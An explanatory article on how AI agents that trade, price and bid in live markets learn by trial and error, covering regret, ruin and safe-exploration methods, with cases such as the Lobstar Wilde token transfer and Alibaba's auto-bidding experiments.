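# Trial and error by AI agents in live markets: trading, pricing and buying with losses that cannot be undone

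## What trial and error in a live market is, and when a loss cannot be undone

AI agents now trade shares and cryptocurrency, set prices and buy goods with real money. They learn partly by acting. An agent places an order or posts a price, and the result affects what it does next. Some of these trials lose money that nobody can recover, and the people who build, study and regulate such systems disagree about how much of this trial and error to allow.

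On 22 February 2026, a crypto trading agent named Lobstar Wilde answered a stranger on X who had asked for money to treat his uncle's tetanus. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent tried to send tokens worth about $300 but sent its wallet's entire holding of that token, worth about $441,000 on paper. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000.

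Reports disagree about the size of the loss. The tokens were a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke with no business behind it, and the price moved fast that weekend. Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, took a figure of $441,788 from the record of the transfer. ForkLog reported that the tokens were worth about $250,000 at the time, which matches the agent's own post on X, and reached $440,000 only afterwards. Both report that the recipient sold them for about $40,000. The sale price is the most useful figure because it is the only one at which anyone bought all the tokens, though a patient seller might have got more. Some X users suspected a publicity stunt, on the thin evidence that the recipient had moved the proceeds to a wallet that already held $50,000.

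### Exploration, exploitation and regret

An agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions, such as placing orders, setting prices or making purchases, without a person approving each one. The deployer is the person or firm that puts the agent into use and gives it money or authority. Lobstar Wilde's deployer was Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, who had given the agent $50,000 in cryptocurrency two days earlier with the goal of making $1 million. A counterparty is whoever is on the other side of a trade, sale or purchase.

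Suppose a shop's agent can price a mug at $10 or $12. At $10 the mug has brought a profit of about $40 a day, and nobody has tried $12. Charging $10 is exploitation, which means taking the action that looks best given what is known so far. Charging $12 for a while is exploration, which means taking an action partly to learn what it brings, even though another looks better now. Say the agent charges $12 for two days, making $30 on each, then $10 for the other eight days of a ten-day run. It earns $380, but would have earned $400 by charging $10 throughout. Regret is the difference between what the best fixed choice would have earned and what the agent earned, which here is $20. If $12 had instead brought $50 a day, an agent that never tried it would have earned $400 when it could have earned $500. Its regret would be $100, and it could not learn this from its own sales figures.

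Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, write regret after T rounds as

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ uₜ(aₜ)

where uₜ(a) is the payoff that action a would have brought in round t, and aₜ is the action the agent took. A seller sees only the second sum. After posting a price it observes the profit at that price and none of the others, a condition that researchers call bandit feedback, after the slot machine. An algorithm counts as "no-regret" if R(T)/T shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, so that on average it does as well as the best fixed choice. It may still have lost a great deal on the way.

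### Three activities that go by the name of trial and error

Some learning algorithms randomise on purpose. Exp3, a standard one, keeps a probability for every available price, draws a price at random using those probabilities, and raises the probability of prices that have earned well. It stores what it learns in that short list of probabilities. Other systems replace the list with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which the rewards from trials in the market change the model itself by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

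A language model trading in an account sends an order, reads the result, and takes it into account in its next step, but its weights don't change. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, points out that this adaptation is temporary because it is limited to the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Language models have also tended to explore too little. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) describes a tendency to over-exploit known rewards in bandit problems, and in the experiments of *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models that weren't explicitly told to explore often settled early on a worse option. These studies used models as old as GPT-4, so their findings may not hold for current ones. Where they do hold, the agent has few costs from experimenting but may never find the better option.

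Finally, developers deploy an agent, watch what happens and revise it. They may change its instructions, tools, spending limits or surrounding code. The model's weights change only if they retrain it.

It is getting harder to separate the model's own adaptation from the developer's revisions. In *EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a second language model does the revising. After each batch of trading days, it reads the trading agent's decisions, reasons and returns, then rewrites the agent's instructions. The trading model's weights stay frozen, but the lessons carry over to later sessions because they are written into the instructions. In simulated trading of 15 large US shares with the model GPT-5-mini, the self-revising agent gained 5.1% in January 2025, while an agent with the same tools and fixed instructions gained 3.3%. In the April 2025 slump, the self-revising agent lost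 6.6% and the fixed one lost 4.7%. The paper identifies a likely difficulty in telling whether a loss came from poor analysis or from a market shock that no analysis would have caught, and whether a gain was luck. Revising after every result will therefore sometimes mean learning from noise.

None of these three descriptions fits what Lobstar Wilde did on 22 February. According to Pash's account, as summarised by SolanaFloor, an earlier session had crashed because a tool name was too long, before the system could save its working memory. The restarted agent still had its personality files and long-term notes, but no record of its wallet balance or of the millions of tokens that strangers had given it soon after launch. It bought a small quantity of tokens for the gift, checked the wallet, found 52 million, treated all of them as the new purchase and sent them. A user on X suggested instead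 that the agent had misread a number by a factor of a thousand, and Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports the same error. Pash's version is more detailed and comes from the person with access to the system.

In either version, this was plainly an error. An exploratory trial tests a question that someone could have written down beforehand, such as what a $12 price would bring, and usually someone has a rough idea of what the answer might cost. Nobody was trying to find out what would happen if the agent gave away everything. Pash did learn something about saving memory before a restart, but he could have learned it with an empty wallet. An account balance doesn't show whether a loss came from a trial or an error, but the distinction matters when deciding how much experimenting to allow, because the value of information can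 justify the cost of a trial but not the cost of an error.

### How far actions can be taken back

Prices are the easiest thing to correct. If the mug agent posts $1 by mistake, it can post $10 the next day, and the shop loses money only on the mugs sold in between. Whether a purchase can be reversed depends on the goods and the contract. A firm whose agent ordered 500 chairs too many may be able to return them, less freight and a restocking fee, but 500 extra crates of lettuce are a loss as soon as they arrive. An agent that bought shares by mistake can sell them, but only at the current price. Exchanges cancel some obviously mistaken trades, under narrow conditions.

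A settled transfer on a public blockchain is much harder to reverse. No single operator keeps the ledger and can be asked to correct it, so the sender gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. Sikder found no indication that anyone had reversed Lobstar Wilde's transfer.

A far larger mistake in the same month was mostly undone, largely because the exchange that made it controlled the records. On 6 February, the South Korean exchange Bithumb credited 695 customers with 620,000 bitcoins, worth more than $40 billion, instead of a small cash promotion. The cause was human error, and no AI agent was involved. Bithumb blocked the accounts within 35 minutes and recovered 99.7% of the coins, RTHK (2026) reported. The credits were entries in Bithumb's internal database, which it could change, and the coins had never moved. Bithumb actually held only 40,000 to 50,000 bitcoins, according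 to fnnews (2026).

Even that recovery left damage, because reversing an entry does not undo what other people did while it stood. The price of bitcoin on the platform dropped sharply, and Bithumb promised to compensate customers whose sales were affected, according to South Korea's financial regulator, the FSC (2026). Some recipients denied that they had to return anything. The Block's *Bithumb turns to legal action to recover lost bitcoin* (2026) reports that in April the exchange asked a court to freeze the last 7 bitcoins.

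Across all uses of agents, irreversible actions look rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls, the single steps by which an agent acts on other software. An AI model, Claude, classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. This figure is weak evidence about markets, because software engineering made up nearly half of the calls and finance no more than a few percent. Cryptocurrency trading for profit was among the most autonomous uses in the same data, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

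A customer who wants an agent to exchange currency also has to hand over the money first. For a service such as writing a report, the customer can instead leave the fee in escrow, with a third party who releases it once the work proves sound. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a proposal from researchers at Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller companies to use escrow for ordinary services and an underwriter for tasks that move funds. The underwriter would charge a premium and reimburse the user if the agent failed. Reimbursement would shift the loss from the user to the underwriter, but it wouldn't recover the money.

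### Recoverable losses, irreversible losses and ruin

A loss is recoverable if the loser has a dependable way to get the money back, such as a refund, a cancelled trade or a court order. It is irreversible if neither these remedies nor a later trade would restore the money by right. SolanaFloor reports that Lobstar Wilde's wallet held more than $300,000 again by the end of that weekend, because the publicity had set off a burst of trading in the token and the agent collected fees on it. The loss was still irreversible, because the fees were lucky new income and gave Pash no claim on the tokens that had left.

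Ordinary investors cannot recover most losses from an agent's bad decisions. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reviewed the disclosures of five companies that now offer trading agents to the public, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. The US scheme that protects brokerage accounts covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, but not trades the customer never intended.

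Ruin is a loss so large that the agent or its owner cannot continue, and so cannot use anything learned. It depends on the size of the loss relative to the funds, and a run of small losses can cause it just as one large loss can. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) defines ruin exactly. An investor starts with a budget B, picks one of several securities in each round, and adds the gain or loss to the budget. The time of ruin is the first round in which the budget reaches zero or less, and play stops there.

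Even an agent that has already found the best option can go broke. If that option wins $1 with probability 0.6 and loses $1 with probability 0.4, an agent that starts with $3 has a 6.4% chance of losing it all in the first three rounds. Over an unlimited run, the classical gambler's-ruin formula puts its chance of ruin at (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30%. With $10 to start, the chance is below 2%. An agent that still has to find the good option makes worse bets in its first rounds, when it is most easily ruined. Riou and colleagues therefore conclude that a successful learner has to exploit whatever looks good early on and explore later. They also prove that with a small starting budget no strategy can guarantee an average regret that shrinks to zero, which is the usual guarantee for ordinary bandit algorithms.

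That promise assumes that the agent can keep playing after any loss. If it can, a $100,000 loss in the first round adds $10 to the per-round average after ten thousand rounds, and ten cents after a million. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory makes this assumption, and that trial-and-error algorithms work only where catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm, is impossible. Instead of adding across steps, as the usual theory does, they multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the overall chance of avoiding it. An agent that is 99% safe at every step gets through a hundred steps about 37% of the time.

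A companion paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. On its own, the agent can learn which is which only by trying one, and by then it is too late to choose the other. The paper's solution is to let the agent ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations. Few market decisions are this extreme, and buying a $12 mug certainly isn't. Putting the whole account into one position funded with borrowed money comes closer.

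### Why a live market differs from a game

Programs became very good at chess and video games by losing an enormous number of rounds, which used some electricity. After each loss, the game restarted with the same rules. A market can't be restarted, and the value of an action there depends on people and programs that are also adjusting what they do.

When the mug agent tries $12, the shop across the road may stay at $10 and take the agent's customers, or it may follow the price up to $12. The result of the trial depends on that response, and the rival's software may be running its own trials that week. Bichler and colleagues show that learning agents in this setting can settle into a stable outcome, cycle or behave chaotically. Regret also becomes a less reliable measure. It compares the agent's earnings with what a fixed price would have earned against the rivals' actual moves, but the rivals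 might have moved differently if the price had been different. People adjust too. Lobstar Wilde had been publicly sending small gifts to users who asked for help, and the story about the uncle arrived after anyone could see that pattern.

The agent's own orders also change the price it is trying to measure. Slippage is the difference between the price expected when an order is sent and the price obtained, and for a large order in a thin market it can wipe out most of the order's value. The man who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens got between 9 and 16 cents per dollar of paper value, depending on the valuation used, because his own selling pushed the price down. A trial sale of $500 worth would not have shown him what the whole holding would fetch, because he could learn that from the market only by selling all of it.

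## The case for letting agents learn with real money

People who want agents to experiment in live markets point out that a seller sees demand only at the prices it posts. If $10 is the wrong price for a mug, the shop earns less than it could every day, and its accounts don't show the difference. They argue that forbidding experiments therefore also costs money, and that this loss is harder to notice than the loss from a failed trial.

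### How a seller can stay wrong for ever

Take a product that costs nothing to make. Daily demand follows one of two curves, where p is the price and q is the number of units sold:

- Curve A: q = 10 − p. The best price is 5, which brings in 25 a day.
- Curve B: q = 20 − 3p. The best price is 3.33, which brings in 33.3 a day.

At a price of 5, both curves predict sales of 5 units. Suppose B is true but the seller believes A. It charges 5 and sells 5 units as expected, so it has no reason to change anything and forgoes 8.3 a day for as long as it stays in business.

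Charging 4 for one day would show the seller whether A or B is true. If A is true, the seller sells 6 units for a total of 24, so the trial costs 1. If B is true, it sells 8 units for a total of 32, which is 7 more than usual, and it can then move to a price of 3.33 and earn the extra 8.3 every day. With 100 days left to trade, the trial is worth making if the seller thinks the probability of B is more than about 1 in 830.

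Economists call the seller's problem incomplete learning. The idea goes back to *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974), which compared a seller choosing between prices to a gambler choosing between slot machines. As *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) summarises the result, even a seller that follows the best possible policy may never learn its demand fully, because experiments cost revenue. Such a seller stops experimenting when it judges that another trial isn't worth the money it would lose now. A firm with few sales left, or one that badly needs cash this month, may be right to stop before it fully knows its demand.

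The case is stronger when the alternative is a seller that never considers the value of learning. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, studied a seller that always charges the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer and updates its beliefs after each sale or refusal. In their main example, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, for which the best prices are 0.78 and 1.33 respectively. The curves cross at a price of 1, a natural compromise that is wrong in both cases. A seller that gives the second curve a probability of two-thirds maximises its expected profit by charging 1. The chance of a sale at that price is the same under both curves, so the seller learns nothing from the customer's decision and keeps charging 1.

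Harrison and colleagues prove that the seller's belief can approach this point but cannot jump past it. Their formula implies that a seller that starts out thinking the two curves equally likely always ends up stuck there if the second curve is true, and half the time if the first is. In their simulations, the loss after 500 customers equalled the profit a fully informed seller would make from about 27 customers, and the loss kept growing in proportion to the number of customers.

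A little forced experimenting stopped the losses from growing. In the best setting Harrison and colleagues tried, the seller charged a test price of 0.5 whenever its belief came near the trap, and lost the profit from about four customers over a run of 2,000. Other test prices away from the crossing point cost the profit from up to 27 customers. A test price of 1, where the curves cross and the seller learns nothing from a sale, cost the profit from as many as 144. Some pairs of curves have no trap, because the seller's preferred price jumps from one side of the crossing point to the other, but traps were typical in the team's other numerical experiments.

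Real sellers rarely know that demand follows one of two curves. *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (den Boer and Zwart, 2014) gives a more general result for a seller that fits a demand line to all its past sales, charges the price that looks best, and fits the line again. They prove that, with positive probability, the seller's price never reaches the best one. The proof covers only a mild case, in which the price sticks at the highest level allowed. They concede that this may be very unlikely and that a manager would raise the ceiling. Their simulations suggest that prices also settle at wrong values between the lowest and highest allowed, where nobody would notice the error.

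### Why one day is not enough

Actual sales vary from day to day. Suppose that in the two-curve example daily sales have a standard deviation of 3 units. At a price of 4, average sales are 6 under curve A and 8 under curve B, so the seller might decide for B whenever it sells more than 7. After a single day, it would choose the wrong curve about 37% of the time. Averaging over more days reduces the noise, but only with the square root of the number of days. Nine days bring the error rate down to 16%, and 25 days bring it below 5%. If A is true, the seller loses 25 in revenue over those 25 days, which is one day's normal revenue.

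A more cautious seller might try 4.5 instead. If A is true, that costs only 0.25 a day. But the two predictions are then only one unit apart, so the seller needs 100 days to reach the same confidence, and the total cost is again 25. In general, the revenue a seller gives up and the information it gains both depend on the square of how far its prices move, as *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014) shows. Smaller steps spread the same cost over more days and delay the gain if B is true.

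### What a square-root regret bound guarantees

Theorists usually measure a learning policy by how fast its regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If the seller is stuck at a wrong price, regret grows in proportion to T. With a good policy, it grows roughly in proportion to √T, so a hundred times as many rounds produce only ten times the regret, and the average regret per round falls to a tenth.

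A rough calculation, leaving out constants, shows where the square root comes from. Let J be the total price variation, measured in squared distances. Experimenting costs about J. The remaining error in the estimated best price costs about 1/J per round, or T/J over T rounds. The sum J + T/J is smallest when J = √T, where it equals 2√T. A seller that varies its prices less than this loses more from pricing errors than it saves on experiments, and the reverse is true if it varies them more.

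Den Boer and Zwart's pricing rule is based on this trade-off. The seller charges the price that looks best unless that price is too close to the average of its past prices. If it is, the seller must choose a price a little further from the average. The range of prices to avoid shrinks as data accumulate. Regret under this rule grows only slightly faster than √T, and Keskin and Zeevi prove that no policy can achieve slower growth than √T in the worst case.

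Learning costs less for a firm that has charged one price for years and knows how much it sells at that price. Sales at any other price, including the best one, then help it estimate the slope of demand, so it keeps learning while it earns. Keskin and Zeevi show that regret in this situation need grow only with the logarithm of T. Going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies √T by about 32 but only doubles log T. They had in mind banks, which often leave a loan rate unchanged for long periods while receiving hundreds of applications a day. For such a firm, the cost of even an expensive month of trials would be small compared with the revenue the trials affect.

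These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. Den Boer and Zwart's model has a single seller, which never runs out of stock and keeps its price between a fixed floor and ceiling. Demand follows a curve of known form that does not change over time. The bound applies only to the expected loss, which is an average over possible outcomes, so any one seller may do much worse.

The guarantee can fail when one of its assumptions does. Loginova and Taylor replace the stream of new customers with one buyer who returns. This buyer may refuse a high price he would be willing to pay, so that the seller will think him poor and charge less next time. In their model, the seller often does best to set prices from which it learns nothing about the buyer.

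*Dynamic Pricing in Two-Sided Markets* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning prices by trial can fail even if no trader behaves strategically. A platform sets one price for three sellers and another for three buyers, and wants to maximise the total gains from their trades. In the worst case, it loses a constant amount every round, forever, although a single price would have been ideal had it known everyone's costs and values. While the platform explores, traders who gain little can take the places of those who gain a lot. Allowing two price groups on each side removes the problem. This remedy is a better-designed experiment, which fits the case for exploring, but a deployer would need to know that its market had this structure.

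### What exploring costs in a weak market

Growth rates leave out the constants, so a business cannot use them alone to work out what learning will cost in dollars. *Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) estimates that cost for a simulated online florist, without using any retailer's data. The florist starts each season with 15 bouquets and cannot restock. In each of 20 periods, its agent chooses how much to bid for clicks from a search engine and how large a discount to offer on a bouquet bought with a vase. The agent does not know how clicks respond to its bids or how much shoppers would pay.

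The agent uses a method called Thompson sampling. It keeps a list of 125 possible markets, each with a probability. In every period it draws one at random according to those probabilities, does what a fully informed florist would do in that market, and updates the probabilities. It tries unlikely possibilities now and then, and stops as the evidence against them builds up. The table compares this method with three alternatives, in a strong market and two weak ones.

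| Total loss over 500 seasons | Strong market | Weak market: shoppers would pay little | Weak market: shoppers differ little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a possible market every period | $25 | $91 | $161 |
| Draws once per season | $37 | $681 | $713 |
| Acts on its average estimate, with no deliberate trials | $11 | $349 | $724 |
| Acts on its average estimate, with random trials | $722 | $1,736 | $3,528 |

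A fully informed florist would earn between $686 and $804 a season in these markets. In the weak markets, the best agent's losses over 500 seasons therefore total 12% and 23% of a single season's revenue. Most of the difference between drawing every period and drawing once a season arises early. An agent that wrongly assumes the market is strong offers small discounts, which shoppers refuse. The agent that redraws every period can correct itself at once, while the other has to wait until the season ends.

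Not experimenting lost the least money in the strong market, because the florist's best bid changes with its stock and ordinary business already produced varied data. The result reversed when advertising worked well but Mohammadi gave the agents a 98% prior belief that it hardly worked. The agent acting on its average estimate placed no bids in 200 runs of 1,000 seasons and lost $465 a season, more than half of what it could have earned. The Thompson sampling agent placed its first bid in the third season on average and lost about $2,000 in total.

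These low costs depend on how much the agent knew at the start. Its list of possible markets described the simulated world correctly, apart from a few unknown numbers. An agent that starts with less knowledge can lose enough to end the business. A Q-learning agent, which had no model of demand and learned only from its revenue, lost about $49,000 over 500 seasons in the strong market, or about 61 seasons' revenue. At the end it was still earning 9% less than the informed florist. In the weak markets it finished at 45% and 18% of the informed florist's revenue.

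Evidence from real buyers is harder to find. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili, 2026) analyses a large Asian app store that uses Thompson sampling to decide which advertiser gets the top slot in its search results. A new app has no record, so the store has to assume some rate at which users will install it. The paper estimates that the most efficient assumption is 0.2%, while the median newcomer achieves 0.13%. A slightly optimistic assumption is worthwhile because it gives newcomers a chance to show how well they perform. The store's revenue, however, would peak at an assumed rate of 10%, where it would be about 32% higher than at 0.2%. Most of the extra money would come from established advertisers, who would have to pay more to outrank newcomers with inflated scores. These estimates, which come from a model fitted to real auctions, suggest that some exploration benefits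 the whole market, but that the platform has a reason to explore much more than is efficient.

### Behaviour that no simulation contains

Exploring in a simulation first would avoid real losses, but companies that run live tests argue that a simulation contains only the behaviour its author thought of. Nof1, which gives language models real money to trade, describes markets as adversarial and unpredictable, unlike fixed test questions. Tests on past prices can also mislead, because a model may have read about the outcome in training. Andon Labs had already built a simulated vending business when it and Anthropic put a model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Customers there asked for tungsten cubes, a request that the author of a simulation might not have thought to include.

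The florist study shows how leaving out one kind of shopper can make a simulation misleading. In its main version, shoppers either buy or leave. Mohammadi then added shoppers who wait when the discount falls below its recent level. The agent recorded each of them as a lost sale, so it underestimated the strength of the market. With very patient shoppers in a weak market, its revenue fell to 69% of what an informed florist would earn if nobody waited. Keeping one discount for the whole season removed the reason to wait and brought revenue back to 94%. Mohammadi could test that remedy only because he had thought of the problem. A florist who had trained an agent on the first version would not have discovered the problem until the agent was used in a real shop.

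This is a good argument for some live trials, since a few real customers can expose a mistake built into all the simulated ones. But the agent shouldn't necessarily do most of its learning in live markets. A simulation can still catch the mistakes its author foresaw, and no one loses money when it does.

### Survival and small stakes

A guarantee about average results over many rounds is of little use to an agent that runs out of money early. The pricing models above mostly leave this possibility out. Their sellers cannot run out of money, and a price floor and ceiling limit the loss in any one round. Trading with borrowed money has no built-in limit on losses, and Riou and colleagues' proof that a learner with a small budget cannot have the usual guarantee applies fully to it.

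Supporters of live learning answer that the deployer chooses the stakes. The gambler with $3 and a 60% chance of winning each $1 bet faced a 30% risk of ruin. With 10-cent bets, the risk falls to about one in 190,000. Price tests are easy to shrink too, since a shop can try a $12 price on one kind of mug for a week. The reply is convincing for such trials, because the worst outcome is one poor week of trade in that mug.

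The reply is weaker in other cases. If the odds are against the agent, smaller bets only postpone ruin, and someone still has to decide when to stop. An agent can't learn some things from small trades, such as what a large holding would fetch if the owner sold all of it. The agent also has to be unable to risk more than the intended stake. Lobstar Wilde meant to give away about $300, but it had access to the whole wallet.

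## The case for testing first and exploring only above a guaranteed floor

Researchers who study safe exploration want the limit on losses built into how an agent learns. They argue that where losses cannot be undone, the agent should try new actions only while its results are guaranteed to stay above a floor. It should first learn what it can from simulations and records of past sales, much as financial regulators make firms test trading algorithms before using them.

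Researchers raised this concern before today's agents existed. García and Fernández surveyed safe methods for reinforcement learning in 2015, and a year later Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration among five practical problems in AI safety. In *Conservative Bandits* (2016), Wu, Shariff and colleagues observed that earlier work had treated the issue as important but had no theory of it. As far as they knew, nobody had required a learner to maintain a minimum return while it was still learning.

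### How an agent earns the right to explore

Wu and colleagues imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Its current website is the baseline, the known policy whose earnings serve as the yardstick. In every round t, the learner has to satisfy

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t

where μ(aₛ) is the average payoff of the action it took in round s, μ₀ is what the baseline earns per round, and α is the share the company is prepared to give up.

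The seller earns 25 a day at its usual price of 5. If α is 0.05, the floor rises by 23.75 a day, so each day at the usual price adds 1.25 to what the seller may lose on trials. After 100 such days, it has earned 2,500 against a floor of 2,375, which leaves 125 to spare. If it knows nothing about demand at other prices, it must allow for a trial day that brings in nothing and uses up 23.75. It can afford one such trial on day 20, or five in a row after 100 days at the usual price.

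Testing first lets the seller explore sooner. If past data have already shown that demand follows one of the two curves from the earlier example, a day at a price of 4 brings in at least 24. That is above the daily floor, so the seller may try that price on the first day.

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, Conservative UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), applies this test when the agent has only partial data. In each round it does the following:

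1. For each option, it works out a range that very probably contains the option's true average payoff. The range narrows as data accumulate.
2. It picks the option with the highest upper end, since that one could be the best.
3. It adds up the low ends of the ranges for everything it has tried so far and for the new choice, plus the known earnings from baseline rounds.
4. If the total is at or above the floor, it tries the option. Otherwise it plays the baseline, which adds to the allowance.

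A cruder method is to play the baseline until the allowance covers any likely loss, and then explore freely. This multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀). Under Conservative UCB, the floor instead adds a term of roughly K/(αμ₀), where K is the number of alternatives to the baseline. This term matters less as the rounds go on, and halving α doubles it. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

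*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) reports simulations of an agent that learns from comparisons between pairs of items. Over 10,000 rounds, keeping to the floor raised the agent's regret by 39%. Always playing the baseline led to 3.5 times the regret of the floor-keeping agent, and that gap would widen in a longer run. The floor raised regret most where it was tight.

Guaranteeing a floor also costs more when the agent is unsure what the baseline earns. Suppose the agent knows only that the baseline earns between 20 and 30 a day. A simple test compares the low estimate for a new action with 95% of the high estimate for the baseline, which is 28.5. Even an action identical to the baseline would fail, because its low estimate would be 20. The method in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) estimates the difference between the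 two actions directly and recalculates the cost of past trials as data come in. In simulations where the agent started with records of the baseline alone, these changes cut the share of rounds in which it had to fall back on the baseline from 94% to 12%. The agent earned 1.9% more than the baseline. An unrestricted learner earned 2.7% more but broke the floor in 16% of runs.

### What the floor does and does not cover

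All these guarantees concern expected earnings, but actual earnings vary more. If daily sales have a standard deviation of 3 units, as in the earlier example, revenue over 100 days at a price of 5 has a standard deviation of 150. A seller that never experimented would still end up below the floor of 2,375 about one time in five. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rules out a guarantee that a learner's actual earnings will never fall behind the baseline's. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) guarantees a floor for actual earnings, but only by assuming that the baseline earns a known, constant amount, which might be true of a fixed rent but isn't true of a shop's sales.

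A floor on the total also lets the agent lose, in one day, all the surplus it has built up above that floor. Some researchers therefore use a stricter rule. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), every action must earn at least 1 − α of the baseline on average. The seller could then never make a trial that might bring in less than 23.75 on average, whatever it had earned before. This rules out large single losses, but also any trial whose result the agent can't roughly predict.

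### Getting more information from the same allowance

Companies often collect data by leaving most customers on the usual policy and giving the rest a random option. Zhu and Kveton (2021) show in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* that this usually leaves unused some of the exploration that an earnings floor permits. Suppose a company gives three options to 10%, 30% and 60% of its customers, and wants to keep at least 80% of its current earnings whatever the options turn out to be worth. Mixing in random choices up to that limit changes the shares to 20.5%, 31.5% and 48%.

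Zhu and Kveton instead cut every share to 80% of its old size, which leaves 8%, 24% and 48%. They give the freed 20 percentage points to the least-used option until it catches up with the next, then split the rest between the two, so the final shares are 26%, 26% and 48%. The floor is the same, but the least-used option gets about 27% more customers, and its estimate is the one that limits how much the company learns. The company can then use the data to compare new policies before it uses any of them.

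In some auctions, a bidder can avoid overpaying without knowing anything about its rivals. Governments often sell emissions permits and bonds in auctions where one bidder wants many units and every winner pays the lowest winning bid. Suppose a firm values its first permit at 6 and its second at 4, and never wants to pay more in total than its permits are worth. It can bid the average, 5, for each. If it wins both, it pays at most 10 for permits worth 10, and if it wins one, it pays at most 5 for a permit worth 6. *Learning Safe Strategies for Value Maximizing Buyers in Uniform Price Auctions* (Golrezaei and Sahoo, 2024) works out all the useful bids of this kind and shows how an agent can learn the best of them. These bids get the firm at least half the value it could have had from riskier bids that happened to stay within its limit. In tests on data based on real auctions, they got much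 more than half.

The firm has to know what the permits are worth to it. An advertiser usually doesn't know what its clicks will cost or bring in, so the limits themselves are uncertain. Castiglioni, Nuara and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Online Bid Optimization with Return-On-Investment and Budget Constraints subject to Uncertainty* that no learning algorithm can then guarantee both a shrinking average regret and a shrinking share of rounds in which it breaks a limit. In their simulations, based on hotel advertising, an unrestricted agent missed its target return on almost every day and overspent on about 60% of days. A safe version almost never did either, and earned 56% as much revenue. This gap overstates the revenue lost to safety, because part of the unrestricted agent's lead came from breaking the limits. When the team relaxed the target return slightly, the safe version earned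 66% to 78% as much. At the looser setting, it missed the original target on about 60% of days, though by small amounts.

### What live exploration cost at Alibaba

The best measurements from a real market come from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, whose agents bid for advertising space on behalf of merchants. Its researchers used to train these agents only in a simulator because they considered live trials too risky, but the simulator predicted live results poorly. In *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022) therefore let an agent explore on Taobao, one of Alibaba's shopping sites. For part of the day, it could bid somewhat more or less than the existing policy would, within a range meant to keep the loss under 5%.

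The limit held at a modest cost in a test on 1,300 advertisers. The exploring agent won ads worth 1.83% less than the existing policy did and spent 0.67% more. A version that chose its bids more randomly lost 3.32%.

The benefit of exploration is harder to establish. After three rounds of it, the newest policy won 3.75% more value than a standard competitor. But the team's first policy, trained before any exploration, already won 3.20% more, so the live trials added only about half a percentage point. Results were less favourable in tests against the policy Alibaba already used, where the first version gained 3.2% and the three later ones gained between 0.5% and 1%.

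Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding*, object that the right width for such a range is very hard to determine, and that a fixed range blocks good bids along with bad ones. Their agent can propose any bid. Every half hour, a rule adds what the campaign has earned so far that day to a forecast of what it would earn if the agent tried its bid and then returned to a safe policy. The bid goes ahead if the sum is at least 1 − ε times a normal day's result, where ε plays the role of α. Otherwise, the agent makes the safe bid.

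Over four rounds, each with data from 20,000 live campaigns, the gain over a fixed policy rose from 1.82% to 3.59%. Li and colleagues report the losses from exploring only for a simulation, where a 5% limit led to no loss and a 40% limit led to a 20% loss. Also in simulation, unrestricted exploration improved the agent by 15%, exploration under their rule by 11%, and exploration within a fixed range by 3%. They prove that expected results stay above the floor, but the proof assumes the forecast is correct, and in practice the agent has to estimate it from past data.

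Live exploration has not become routine, even at Alibaba. In *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025) still train on recorded data for safety reasons and keep the new policy close to bidding patterns that did well in the records. To limit exposure, the live test of the bidding agent *HOBA* (2026) started on 5% of ads, with a total budget of $2.1 million. In a seven-day live test, *PRO-Bid* (2026) kept to advertisers' cost and return limits 6.18% more often than the system it was compared with. That higher overall rate does not guarantee that any one advertiser's limits will be met.

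A staged rollout gives the platform a crude floor. If an agent controls only 5% of ads, and those ads account for 5% of the total value, wasting their entire budget can't reduce the total by more than 5%, as long as the other ads are unaffected. This floor doesn't protect the merchants whose ads are in the 5%.

### Where the guarantees break down

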